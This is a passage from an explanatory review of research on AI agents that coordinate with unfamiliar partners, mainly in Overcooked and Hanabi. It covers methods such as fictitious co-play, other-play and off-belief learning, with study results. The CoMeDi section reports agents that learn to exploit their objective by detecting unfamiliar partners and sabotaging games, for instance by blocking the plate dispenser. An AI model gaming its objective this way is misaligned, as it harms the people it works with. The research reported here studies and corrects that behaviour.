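The first reason is weak, because a group of three is unlikely to contain much variety. The second is stronger. The joint planner faced no unfamiliar states, so its losses must have come largely from expecting the wrong behaviour from its partner. But this shows only that an accurate model of the partner helps. The planner did much worse with the clone than with an accurate model, so the planning experiments don't support the idea that an approximate human model is good enough.

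The trained agents do have trouble with unfamiliar states. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that the 2019 team released and found that even the human-aware ones stalled in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down, though they could do every step needed to make another soup. Practising with one clone had evidently exposed them to too few of the kitchen's possible states. Gessler and colleagues later traced most of the shortfall in pairs of separately trained self-play agents to this lack of coverage.

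Knott and colleagues varied the states and the partners separately, in four new layouts. To vary the states, they started each training game from a random moment in a recording of two people playing. They then gave the agents small tests with an obvious right answer, such as picking up a finished soup from a counter or getting out of a partner's way. The varied starts improved performance on most of these tests. But they did not raise the clone-trained agents' average score with a collection of simulated partners, and they lowered the score of agents that had trained with a hand-designed human model.

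By contrast, replacing the single clone with 20 improved both the test results and the average score. All 20 were trained on the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, so the agents benefited from more varied partners without any new human data.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested a more decisive experiment: training one agent to play in arbitrary kitchens. An agent that cannot memorise a layout might have to learn more general ways of coordinating, perhaps the ones people use, and self-play might then be enough. Strouse and colleagues took a small step in this direction by training each agent on all five layouts at once. Their self-play agent still did worse with people than their clone-trained one, but five kitchens are few enough to memorise. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) explores the broader idea of varying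 both kitchens and partners, and tests its agents with 73 people.

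## Can a varied population of artificial partners replace human data?

If agents benefit from varied partners even when those partners don't resemble real people, researchers may not need recordings of people. Recordings cost money and are limited in supply, while a computer can generate artificial partners indefinitely. The hard part is making them differ in ways that matter to a person in the kitchen.

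### Thirty-two agents that never meet

Training together erodes variety. Suppose 32 agents practise in random pairs in Coordination Ring, and a share x of them goes clockwise. A clockwise agent meets a compatible partner with probability x, and a counterclockwise agent with probability 1 − x. Once x passes one half, any counterclockwise agent would score more by switching, and each switch increases x, until the whole group goes clockwise.

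In *fictitious co-play*, Strouse and colleagues prevent this by first training 32 partner agents separately through self-play. The agents start from different random seeds, so some may settle on going clockwise and others on going counterclockwise, and no later training makes them converge. Each agent trains for a billion timesteps, and the researchers save its policy every 10 million. They keep three of these saved versions, or *checkpoints*, for each agent: the untrained network, the finished expert, and the version that scored closest to half the expert's score.

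A new agent then trains with these 96 frozen policies, one drawn at random for each game, and learns to maximise

(1/96) Σᵢ Σ_c J(π, πᵢ,c),

where i runs over the 32 agents and c over the three checkpoints of each. In other words, it learns a best response to the whole pool. The seeds supply different conventions, and the checkpoints supply different levels of skill. Because the partners are frozen, they never learn to accommodate the new agent, so it has to do all the adapting. Its network has a memory, which lets it adjust to what a partner did earlier in the game.

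Fictitious co-play takes its name from fictitious play, an older idea in game theory in which a player responds to the whole record of an opponent's past strategies. Competitive programs practise against their past versions to avoid cycling through the same strategies. In fictitious co-play, the past versions serve as less skilled teammates.

### What the beginners add

Strouse and colleagues also trained agents with altered pools. The table shows the average number of soups per 540-timestep game across all five layouts. "Mixed networks" means that the 32 agents also differed in network size and in whether they had a memory.

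| Training pool | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints per agent | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Experts only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three checkpoints, mixed networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Experts only, mixed networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut the score with the proxy by more than half, even though the pool still contained 32 independently trained experts. The number of agents mattered less. An agent trained with twelve policies of mixed ability, taken from only four agents, scored 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, far more than one trained with the 32 experts. With checkpoints from 32 agents, the score rose to 10.6, then levelled off, reaching 10.8 with 128.

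An untrained network acts roughly at random, so the best response to it is mostly to cook alone and work around its wandering. The finished agent did this well, making 8.6 deliveries with an untrained partner, not far short of its 10.6 with the proxy. This is useful with a human novice, but it is closer to self-reliance than to coordination. One participant in the human study complained of partners that acted independently when they could have let her hand them tomatoes and plates, though she didn't say which agents she meant.

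### The test with people

In the study with 114 people, teams with a fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams whose agent was trained by self-play, in a co-trained population of 32, or with a clone as its partner (p < .001 for each comparison). Teams again scored significantly lower when the fictitious co-play agent was trained without the earlier checkpoints.

After every second game, participants reported which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured fictitious co-play over all other types, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = .047). The fictitious co-play agent also moved more than the others in every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests it spent less time blocked. It used the two pots about as evenly as people did, with a score of 0.11 compared with 0.14 for people.

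This comparison used little human data, however. Strouse and colleagues recorded about 60,000 actions across the five kitchens and used half of them to train the clone, or roughly 6,000 per kitchen. They then compared an agent that had practised with this one clone to an agent that had practised with 96 partners. The result is good evidence that practising with varied partners helps more than practising with a single clone trained on a small amount of human data. A fairer comparison would use many clones, as Knott and colleagues did in simulation. Strouse and colleagues proposed testing that approach with people.

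Fictitious co-play also uses computation in place of human recordings, and training the partner pool alone took 32 billion timesteps. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may need unrealistically large pools, and the method has had weak results in Hanabi.

### Making partners differ on purpose

Different seeds can still lead to the same habits. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore pay each member of a population a bonus for doing what the others rarely do. They average the members' policies,

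π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s),

and give a member who takes action a in state s a reward of R − α log π̄(a | s), where α sets the size of the bonus. Suppose four of five agents always turn left at some corner and the fifth always turns right. Before multiplying by α, the bonus is −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 for turning left and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for turning right, so the fifth agent has a reason to stay different.

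Agents can also earn the bonus by behaving erratically. If each of five agents always takes the same action in a given state, the entropy of their average policy (a measure of how unpredictable it is) can't exceed log 5 ≈ 1.61. Choosing purely at random among the six actions gives log 6 ≈ 1.792. In Counter Circuit, the two largest values of α that Zhao and colleagues tried produced an entropy of 1.791, so at least some of the apparent variety there was randomness.

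Zhao and colleagues train their final agent most often with the partners it does worst with. Otherwise it could raise its average score by perfecting its play with easy partners and neglecting the rest. If it always trains with the hardest partner, it maximises its lowest score across the pool. They prove that this also guarantees a minimum score with a person, provided that some member of the pool plays almost exactly as she does, but the training procedure can't check whether any member does.

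When paired with people, the agent had the highest average score across the five layouts, about the same as pairs of people. But the fictitious co-play agent it beat used a pool built from only ten agents, and the self-play results came from the 2019 study.

#### Conventions that clash

Some differences in behaviour don't matter to a partner. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may act differently at every step, yet either could replace the other without costing the team a soup. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, count a convention as new only if it works badly with the ones they already have. Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one after another. Each new policy π maximises

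J(π, π) − α J(π, π\*) + β J_M(π, π\*),

where π\* is the earlier convention that π works with best. The first two terms reward π for scoring well with its own copy and badly with π\*.

Agents trained with only those two terms learn to cheat. An agent might begin by leaving a plate in an odd place, where its own copy would pick it up. If the plate stays there, the agent can tell that its partner is not its copy and sabotage the game. Its score with π\* is then very low, even if the two policies cook exactly the same way.

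The third term, J_M, discourages this. It is the agent's score in *mixed-play*, where a game begins with a random mixture of moves from the agent's own convention and the earlier one. At a random moment, a copy of the agent takes over as its partner without warning, and only the points after that count. An agent that responds to an untouched plate with sabotage will therefore often sabotage itself. In a small test game on a balance beam, a player stepped off the beam in 16% of games between conventions when β was zero, and never did so with mixed-play. When β was too large, however, the new convention reproduced the old one in 24% of games.

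Sarkar and colleagues then trained an agent by self-play while also teaching it to imitate the whole set of conventions. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with this agent, 2.48 with a version that left out mixed-play and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25. The study didn't include fictitious co-play or a clone-trained agent.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that mixed-play doesn't always prevent sabotage. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi agents scored 220 with their own partners but 2 with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser when paired with an unfamiliar partner.

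Their own method, rational policy gradient, requires every policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. An agent that always blocks the dispenser fails this test, because blocking is not the best response to any partner. To enforce the rule, the researchers give each agent a private training partner called a *manipulator*. The agent tries only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its own play so that the agent, by adapting to it, learns habits that clash with those of the other agents. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

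The rule still allows an agent that turns to sabotage only after a failed greeting. Such an agent is a best response to its own copy because the greeting never fails between them. Lauffer and colleagues also give each agent a small reward for scoring with the other agents, which may rule out this kind of sabotage in practice.

In Cramped Room, their agents scored 240 both with their own copies and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity. Yet they also used the method to find a bad partner for a fixed self-play agent, and its score dropped from 240 to 4.6. The agent expected the two cooks to circle clockwise, and the new partner sensibly went counterclockwise. The two results are compatible if the kitchen allows different conventions but a flexible agent can follow any of them at no cost. (All these partners were artificial.)

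#### Partners from a single network

Training a separate network for every partner takes a lot of compute. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* introduces GAMMA, which instead trains a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress recordings of play into short lists of numbers and to reconstruct the recordings from them. Each list describes a way of playing. Sampling a new list produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those in the recordings. The recordings can come from artificial agents or from people, so the method can use human data but doesn't require it.

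Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, get their variety by making parts of the game unattractive. They pick a state s̃ and train a partner with the reward

R − α / (distance from s̃ + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If s̃ involves standing in a particular passage, the partner learns to cook without using that passage. A single network receives s̃ as an input and learns to play well for many choices of it, so changing s̃ yields a different partner. The main agent never sees s̃ and earns the ordinary reward. It practises with its own copies half the time and with these partners the other half.

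A partner that avoids essential states, such as picking up a plate, is useless, so the method estimates how much blocking each state would lower a pair's score and gradually stops blocking the ones that would lower it most. In Counter Circuit, agents from separate training runs averaged 168 points when paired. The average fell to 38 when training left out the state-blocked partners, and to 69 when it left out practice with the agents' own copies.

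Kang and colleagues also had 40 people play one-minute games with state-blocking agents and agents trained by earlier methods. The state-blocking agents had the highest scores in all five layouts, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth cooperation.

### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

A different approach keeps self-play and varies the task, as Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues trained agents with their own copies in randomly generated kitchens. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The agents had no fixed layout to memorise, so they had to learn what onions are used for. The researchers hoped they would also learn general habits, such as stepping aside.

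Jha and colleagues tested their agents, which had trained in varied kitchens, with 80 people. Half played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring, both of which were kept out of the training set. The agents still outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained in those two kitchens (p < .001). They scored lower than agents trained by E3T, a method that adds random actions to the partner in self-play and trains a network to predict the partner's next action. But people rated the agents from varied kitchens more highly than the E3T agents, and collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way sometimes lowers the score, especially when people are following a poor plan.

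These agents became good partners without needing to train with a varied set of partners. One plausible reason is that in most random kitchens, one cook is clearly closer to the onions and the other to the plates. Habits that work across such kitchens leave fewer arbitrary choices for two strangers to disagree about.

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, had far less success. They trained agents on generated kitchens and tested them on the five standard ones. Their best method averaged 13 points a game, less than one soup is worth, while agents trained directly on the test kitchens averaged 217. With unfamiliar partners, the best agents often did only slightly better than a player choosing actions at random.

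Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained the agents of Jha and colleagues and tested them on 32 other layouts, many of them mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of simple ones. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 games. Ruhdorfer and colleagues argue that the original test was too easy because the training kitchens were variations on the test kitchens. This criticism is largely fair, since the generator keeps the walls of one of the five standard layouts, possibly rotated, and rearranges only the equipment. An agent tested in Counter Circuit has therefore practised within the same walls, although it has never seen that exact kitchen.

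The challenge's own agents had other handicaps, though. They trained for about 400 million timesteps, compared with 3 billion for the agents of Jha and colleagues, and roughly a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to cook in. The choice of training kitchens also matters. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) selects them by the scores agents earn in them, and its agents did better than those trained on random kitchens when paired with a human proxy in five unseen layouts. So task variety can improve coordination with unfamiliar partners, but the evidence comes from kitchens fairly similar to the training kitchens.

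### The price of preparing for everyone

All these methods widen the range of partners or situations that an agent can handle. Shah's game of heads or tails, in which two players win by saying the same word, suggests that this should come at a price. The price is easy to write down. If partner πᵢ turns up with probability wᵢ, then

max over π of Σᵢ wᵢ J(π, πᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ [max over π of J(π, πᵢ)].

The left side is the best that one agent can do with the whole mixture of partners, and the right side is what specialists could do, each matched to its own partner. The two sides are equal only if one policy does as well with each partner as that partner's specialist would.

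In one round of heads or tails, with half the partners saying each word, specialists always win and a single agent wins half the time. Over 20 rounds with a partner who never changes her word, an agent can guess once and then copy her, so it loses only half a round on average. But if the partner may follow any rule, with every sequence of words equally likely, the agent can't predict her next word from her past ones and again wins half the time.

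Shah's remark therefore holds for partners drawn from all possible agents. With a narrower range, the agent's overall loss depends on how quickly a partner's behaviour reveals her convention and how badly the agent does until then. A cook in Coordination Ring reveals her direction within a few steps, and a wrong guess causes one collision.

Kang and colleagues provide figures that seem to test this. Each cell gives the self-play score first and then the cross-play score between seeds.

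| Layout | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 87 / 83 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 142 / 143 | 333 / 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 / 187 | 224 / 227 | 203 / 205 | 257 / 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 38 / 43 | 193 / 160 |

Fictitious co-play agents do better than self-play agents when paired with strangers and worse when paired with their own copies. The lower score with copies doesn't measure the trade-off, because a fictitious co-play agent never practises with its own copy, which is as new to it as any other partner. The agents also trained for only 30 million timesteps here, far fewer than in the original study.

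State blocking is more informative because its agents do practise with their own copies. They did much better with unfamiliar partners and lost almost nothing in self-play, where they even beat the self-play agents in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring. Kang and colleagues tuned the method separately for each environment, which gives it an advantage, but the result still shows that agents in these kitchens can learn to work with a wider range of partners with little loss in self-play.

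The same holds in a game with many more conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. Fictitious co-play raised the score with other runs' agents only to 236, perhaps because its pool covered too few of the 24 divisions. State blocking raised it to 957. The agents can watch each other move, so one that has practised with enough different partners can see where the others are heading and take the remaining goal.

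How well an agent recognises its partner depends partly on the agent's own design. In *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) changed only the learner. The upper level of their agent watches how the partner plays and picks one of five or six "skills", and the lower level carries it out, with a bonus for making the skills produce distinct behaviour. With 24 people, it outscored an earlier two-level agent in all five layouts, by between 30% and 75% according to the paper's table, though the text gives 22% to 47%. Both agents trained with the same partners, so a better pool can't explain the difference.

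Jha and colleagues did find the trade-off between kitchens. Extra training in a single layout improved their agents' cross-play there but made them worse in new kitchens. This decline might not occur if the agents continued to practise in other kitchens during the extra training.

### What makes a pool resemble people?

A varied pool of artificial partners can still miss the ways in which people vary. Sarkar and colleagues checked which of CoMeDi's eight conventions people followed in Coordination Ring. Of 5,000 moments from games with the agent, they could match 2,349 to a particular convention. Half of these fitted the first, which is the ordinary self-play convention, 25% fitted the third, and 15% fitted the eighth. Three conventions never appeared.

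Twenty of the 25 people followed the first convention more than any other, yet the self-play agent that knew only this convention had the lowest score in the study. No one stuck to a single convention throughout. An agent needs to cope with lapses and changes of mind even when it has correctly identified what its partner usually does. (The people were responding to CoMeDi's agent, so they might have divided up differently with another partner.)

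The success of half-trained partners in fictitious co-play also suggests that people differ from self-play experts largely by being slow and making mistakes. E3T relies mainly on this kind of variety and has no pool of conventions, yet in Jha and colleagues' study its agents scored higher with people than fictitious co-play agents did. In Kang and colleagues' tests with agents from other training runs, E3T did worse, scoring 38 in Counter Circuit against 107 for fictitious co-play. The two studies used different implementations, so the comparison is loose. If it holds, separately trained AI agents mainly need to handle each other's rigid conventions, while an agent that works with people gains more from tolerating mistakes.

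Neither kind of pool contains partners who learn during the game, as people do. Most partners also optimize only for the score, though some researchers build pools whose members have their own preferences. Human data could still help researchers choose among artificial partners. A few thousand recorded moments of play may be too few to train a good clone, but could be enough to show, for example, that people never use three of the eight conventions in a pool.

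## Can separately trained agents settle on compatible conventions before they meet?

Training with a varied pool of partners prepares an agent for conventions that strangers may already have. If developers are willing to use the same training method, they can instead choose one that leads every training run to compatible conventions. Hu and colleagues proposed such a method, *other-play*, in 2020 and introduced it with a game about levers.

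### Nine good levers and a slightly worse one

Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers without talking to each other. Nine levers are worth 1 point, and the tenth is worth 0.9. If they pull the same lever, they earn its value. Otherwise they earn nothing.

The rules don't distinguish between the nine 1-point levers, so a player who wants one of them can only choose at random. If both players do this, they pick the same lever with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 points on average. Only one lever pays 0.9 points, so two players who both look for a lever that can't be confused with another will pull that one and earn 0.9 every time.

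Hedging doesn't help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks at random from the other nine, their expected reward is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest when q is 1. The odd lever would still be the better choice if its reward were only 0.12.

Self-play trains an agent to maximize its score with a copy of itself, so the agent settles on one of the 1-point levers rather than the 0.9-point lever. Over 30 runs, self-play agents learned to earn 1 point with their own partners but could not coordinate with agents from other runs. Other-play agents earned 0.9 points with both kinds of partner.

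### Shuffling the labels

A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling of its states, actions and observations that leaves every probability and reward unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards change. In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 relabellings. The ranks are not, because players must build each stack from 1 to 5.

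Relabelling also turns one policy into another. If π is a policy that hints red to mean "discard your oldest card", then for some symmetry φ, the policy φ(π) hints blue to mean the same thing. Both score equally well with their own copies, but they may fail together. Self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), the score of two players who trained together. Other-play instead maximises

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

the average score over all the known symmetries φ, with equal weight on each. The policy "always pull the third lever" earns 1 in self-play, but relabelling moves the partner's choice to each of the nine good levers equally often, so its other-play value is only 1/9. No symmetry moves the odd lever, so "pull the odd lever" keeps its value of 0.9.

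In Hanabi, other-play randomly relabels the colours for each player before every training game, so one player's red may be the other's green. A convention that depends on a particular colour then fails during training, just as it would with a separately trained partner. The rest of the training stays the same, so researchers can add other-play to almost any self-play algorithm.

### Why two designers would both choose it

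Hu and colleagues treat the choice of a training method as a game between the designers. They call a pair of methods a *meta-equilibrium* if neither designer could do better by switching while the other doesn't, and they prove that both designers using other-play is the best meta-equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the levers have no names or positions, so a training method cannot distinguish π from φ(π) and must produce each relabelled version with equal probability. In effect, each designer sends an even mixture of all the relabelled versions of some policy, and other-play picks the policy whose mixture scores best.

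The result assumes that both designers know all the symmetries and that training finds the best policy. Even then, other-play can have several best policies that don't work together. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-round game with two identical levers. If the players happen to match in the first round, they can match again if both repeat their choice or if both switch. No relabelling of the levers turns "repeat" into "switch", so one run may learn to repeat and another to switch.

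The problem does not arise with three levers. After a match, repeating is the only unambiguous choice, because switching would leave two levers to choose from. After a mismatch, both players can choose the lever that neither has used. If each match is worth one point, they average 1/3 of a point in the first round and 1 point in the second.

The designers must also agree to use other-play, and each must then write a program for it. Researchers nearly always test this with a single program and different seeds. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) instead made 22 versions of other-play that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. They trained eight agents with each version to play Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Half the versions played too poorly with their own copies to be worth pairing with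 others. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This is reassuring, but a single team wrote all the versions, probably from one reading of the method, and two companies working from a written description might read it differently.

### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added other-play to the *simplified action decoder* (SAD), one of the strongest self-play methods for Hanabi at the time. They trained 12 agents with each combination in the table, using three seeds for each of four network designs. In the auxiliary task, an agent predicts which of its own cards are playable and which are safe to discard.

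| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The 12 SAD agents played almost perfectly with copies of themselves but very poorly with each other. Combining other-play with the auxiliary task raised their cross-play score to 22.07 without lowering their self-play score. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, apparently because it encourages agents to act on facts about their cards.

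Other-play also removes only conventions that depend on *which* colour a player names. One agent trained with it, but without the auxiliary task, used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't remove this convention, and a partner who doesn't know it will misread every colour hint.

### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the best other-play bot and one with a leading self-play bot from earlier work, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so that a lucky deal could not favour either bot.

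People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They ran out of lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot, and the averages include the points from those games. The other-play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two (p = 0.004).

The difference is large for such a small test, but other-play may not account for all of it, because the test used one trained bot per method and the two bots came from different training set-ups. People still lost nearly half their games with the better bot.

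The self-play bot scored a respectable 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds, but it was a terrible partner for people. High cross-play between seeds of one network design is evidently a weak test of how well an agent coordinates with people.

### Fixing how agents interpret the past

In self-play, the meaning of a hint and the habit of using it develop together. Suppose Ann happens to hint green slightly more often when Bob's fifth card is playable. Bob then gains by playing his fifth card after a green hint, which gives Ann a reason to hint green more consistently when that card is playable. Almost any code can start this way, including codes that other-play does not remove.

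Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break the loop by fixing in advance how players interpret past moves. Their method works as follows:

1. The designers choose a *reference policy*, π₀. The usual choice is a player who picks legal moves at random.
2. On her turn, a player works out how likely each possible hand is, as if π₀ had chosen every move so far. A random player names green for no particular reason, so a green hint shows which cards are green and nothing more.
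3. She then chooses the move that will earn the most from this point on, assuming that everyone will play the new policy, π₁, for the rest of the game.
4. Her partner will interpret her move in the same literal way. She gains nothing from a secret code, but she can gain from telling him a fact he needs.

Write τⁱ for everything player i has seen, and τ for a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of the player's position is then

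V(τⁱ) = E[ V^π₁(τ) ],

where the average runs over the histories that she considers possible under π₀, and V^π₁(τ) is what the team would go on to earn from τ by playing π₁. The policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the value of the move on the same assumptions and T is a small positive number. A smaller T makes the player more likely to choose the best move.

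Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has only one possible result for a given π₀ and T. The reasoning works backward from the last turn of the game. The player's beliefs depend only on π₀, so the value of each final move is fixed, and so is the probability of choosing it. These fix the value of every move on the turn before, and so on back to the first turn. Two designers who agree on π₀ and T should therefore arrive at the same policy without any contact.

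Hanabi has too many possible histories for exact calculation, so the researchers train a network to predict a player's hand as if π₀ had made all the earlier moves. The training program samples a hand from these predictions, simulates the chosen move and the partner's reply with that hand, and trains the agent on the result. This requires a simulator that can start the game from any sampled position.

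In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, but half of them switch it on for a cat and half for a dog, so separately trained pairs score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't. Off-belief learning agents always remove the barrier and score 5 with any partner trained in the same way.

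#### Adding conventions one level at a time

Designers can repeat the procedure with π₁ as the new reference policy. A level-2 player interprets past moves as the choices of a sensible partner who shares useful facts. If her partner passes up a move that looked good, she infers that he has seen a reason against it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way. Each level adds some conventions that follow from the level below rather than from chance events in training.

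| Level | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 |
| 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 |
| 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

Level 1 agents use no conventions, and their score of nearly 21 out of 25 shows how well a team can do in Hanabi without them. For more than 60% of the cards they play, these agents know both the colour and the rank. By level 4, the agents match other-play in self-play and beat its cross-play score of 21.77, which it reached with the same network.

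Off-belief learning is guaranteed to reach a single result only when players take turns. When two players pull levers at once, it becomes ordinary self-play because there are no past moves to interpret. Designers can pretend that one player moves first and hide that move from the other, but the order they choose can change the policy. This makes the method awkward for Overcooked, where both cooks move at every step. Hu and colleagues also point out that people adapt to each other and set up new conventions during a game, which their agents cannot do.

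### What designers no longer have to supply

Other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and off-belief learning needs a simulator that can restart from imagined positions. Several other methods reduce these demands.

*K-level reasoning* needs neither. It starts with a random player and trains each level as a best response to the one below. Unlike in off-belief learning, a level-1 agent expects its partner to keep playing randomly, so it has no reason to give a useful hint. In the 2020 study, Hu and colleagues trained ten levels one after another in Hanabi, and the best cross-play score was below 7. Cui, Hu and colleagues got much better results in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training all the levels at once. The level below keeps changing, so the level above cannot develop a code that depends on its particular habits. They also used a final agent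 that practises with every level, most often the top two.

An *equivariant* policy treats relabelled situations in correspondingly relabelled ways. If it plays its first card after a certain red hint, it also does so after the equivalent blue one. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build this property into the network by running the agent on several relabelled versions of the game, translating its answers back and averaging them. This works on agents that have already finished training, and it needs only some of the symmetries. With 10 of Hanabi's 120 colour permutations, the cross-play score of one group of self-play agents rose from 10.53 to 13.62, and that of other-play agents from 15.32 to 16.48. The second gain shows that other-play had not fully removed the agents' colour preferences. SAD agents, however, rose only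 from 2.52 to 3.61, so averaging cannot rescue agents with very peculiar codes. (An agent that moves at random is perfectly equivariant too.)

#### Learning the relabellings

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, agents learn relabellings by playing, so designers don't have to list the symmetries. These relabellings form a broader class than the game's own symmetries. Each one turns good self-play policies into other policies that score equally well, even if the game then unfolds differently. Suppose matching on A earns a point immediately, while matching on B earns a point one turn later. Swapping A and B changes the timing of the reward, so it isn't a symmetry of the game. But the total is the same, and one separately trained agent might learn "always A" while another learns "always B".

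In Hanabi, each designer trains six self-play agents and picks 64 random pairs of actions to swap. For each swap, a network learns to relabel what the agents observe so that they still score well. The designer keeps the 11 best relabellings and uses them for other-play. Agents trained with plain PPO scored 4.02 in cross-play. Other-play raised this to 8.61 with all 120 colour permutations and to 21.64 with the 11 learned relabellings.

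The same method looks less successful in OvercookedV2. It raised the agents' cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8, but their self-play score, earned with their own training partners, fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents became much worse at the game.

#### Turning up the randomness

PPO includes a small bonus for entropy (unpredictability), which keeps an agent trying different actions while it learns. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) make this bonus much larger, then have the agent always take its most probable action after training. With this method, designers do not have to supply symmetries, a reference policy or a special simulator.

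One of the paper's examples shows why this might work. Two players each choose A, B or C, and both receive the points in the table.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| You play A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| You play B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| You play C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn to play A together or B together and earn 2. If half the runs settle on A and half on B, separately trained agents average 0 when paired. If the entropy bonus keeps agents close to random during training, the outcome changes. Against a random partner, A and B each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while C always earns 1. Agents in every run therefore learn to prefer C, and once the researchers remove the randomness, any two agents earn 1 together.

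Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of this general kind has a finite bonus size above which training always leads to the same policy, wherever it starts, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised learner that stores a separate number for every action in every situation and changes these numbers in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered learning from noisy samples, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake in it.

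In two-player Hanabi, simply raising PPO's entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased its cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while its self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. The new cross-play score beat the 24.30 that Forkel and colleagues obtained with six levels of off-belief learning, which took more than 240 hours per training run, compared with more than 40 for PPO. Earlier studies that used PPO as a weak baseline had evidently understated how well it could do in cross-play.

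The method fails when a good plan depends on a reliable partner. Suppose removing the barrier in the game with the cat and the dog takes 8 points off the score. Alice should still remove it, since she and Bob finish with 2 points if he then guesses correctly, but only 1 if she ends the game. But a Bob who is random enough to avoid arbitrary codes is also too random to guess correctly, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the agents were too random to learn to play well.

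The method also fails in the lever game, for a related reason. Against a partner who pulls all ten levers about equally often, a 1-point lever earns 0.1 on average and the odd lever earns 0.09. Agents will therefore slightly prefer the nine 1-point levers, and when each pulls only its favourite, they match one time in nine. K-level reasoning fails here too, as Hu and colleagues noted, because the best response to a random partner is a 1-point lever. So several of the methods that do well in Hanabi would fail the game used to introduce zero-shot coordination. Separately trained agents can coordinate more easily in Hanabi because hints convey facts, which they can use in addition to the symmetries.

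### When the options are all alike

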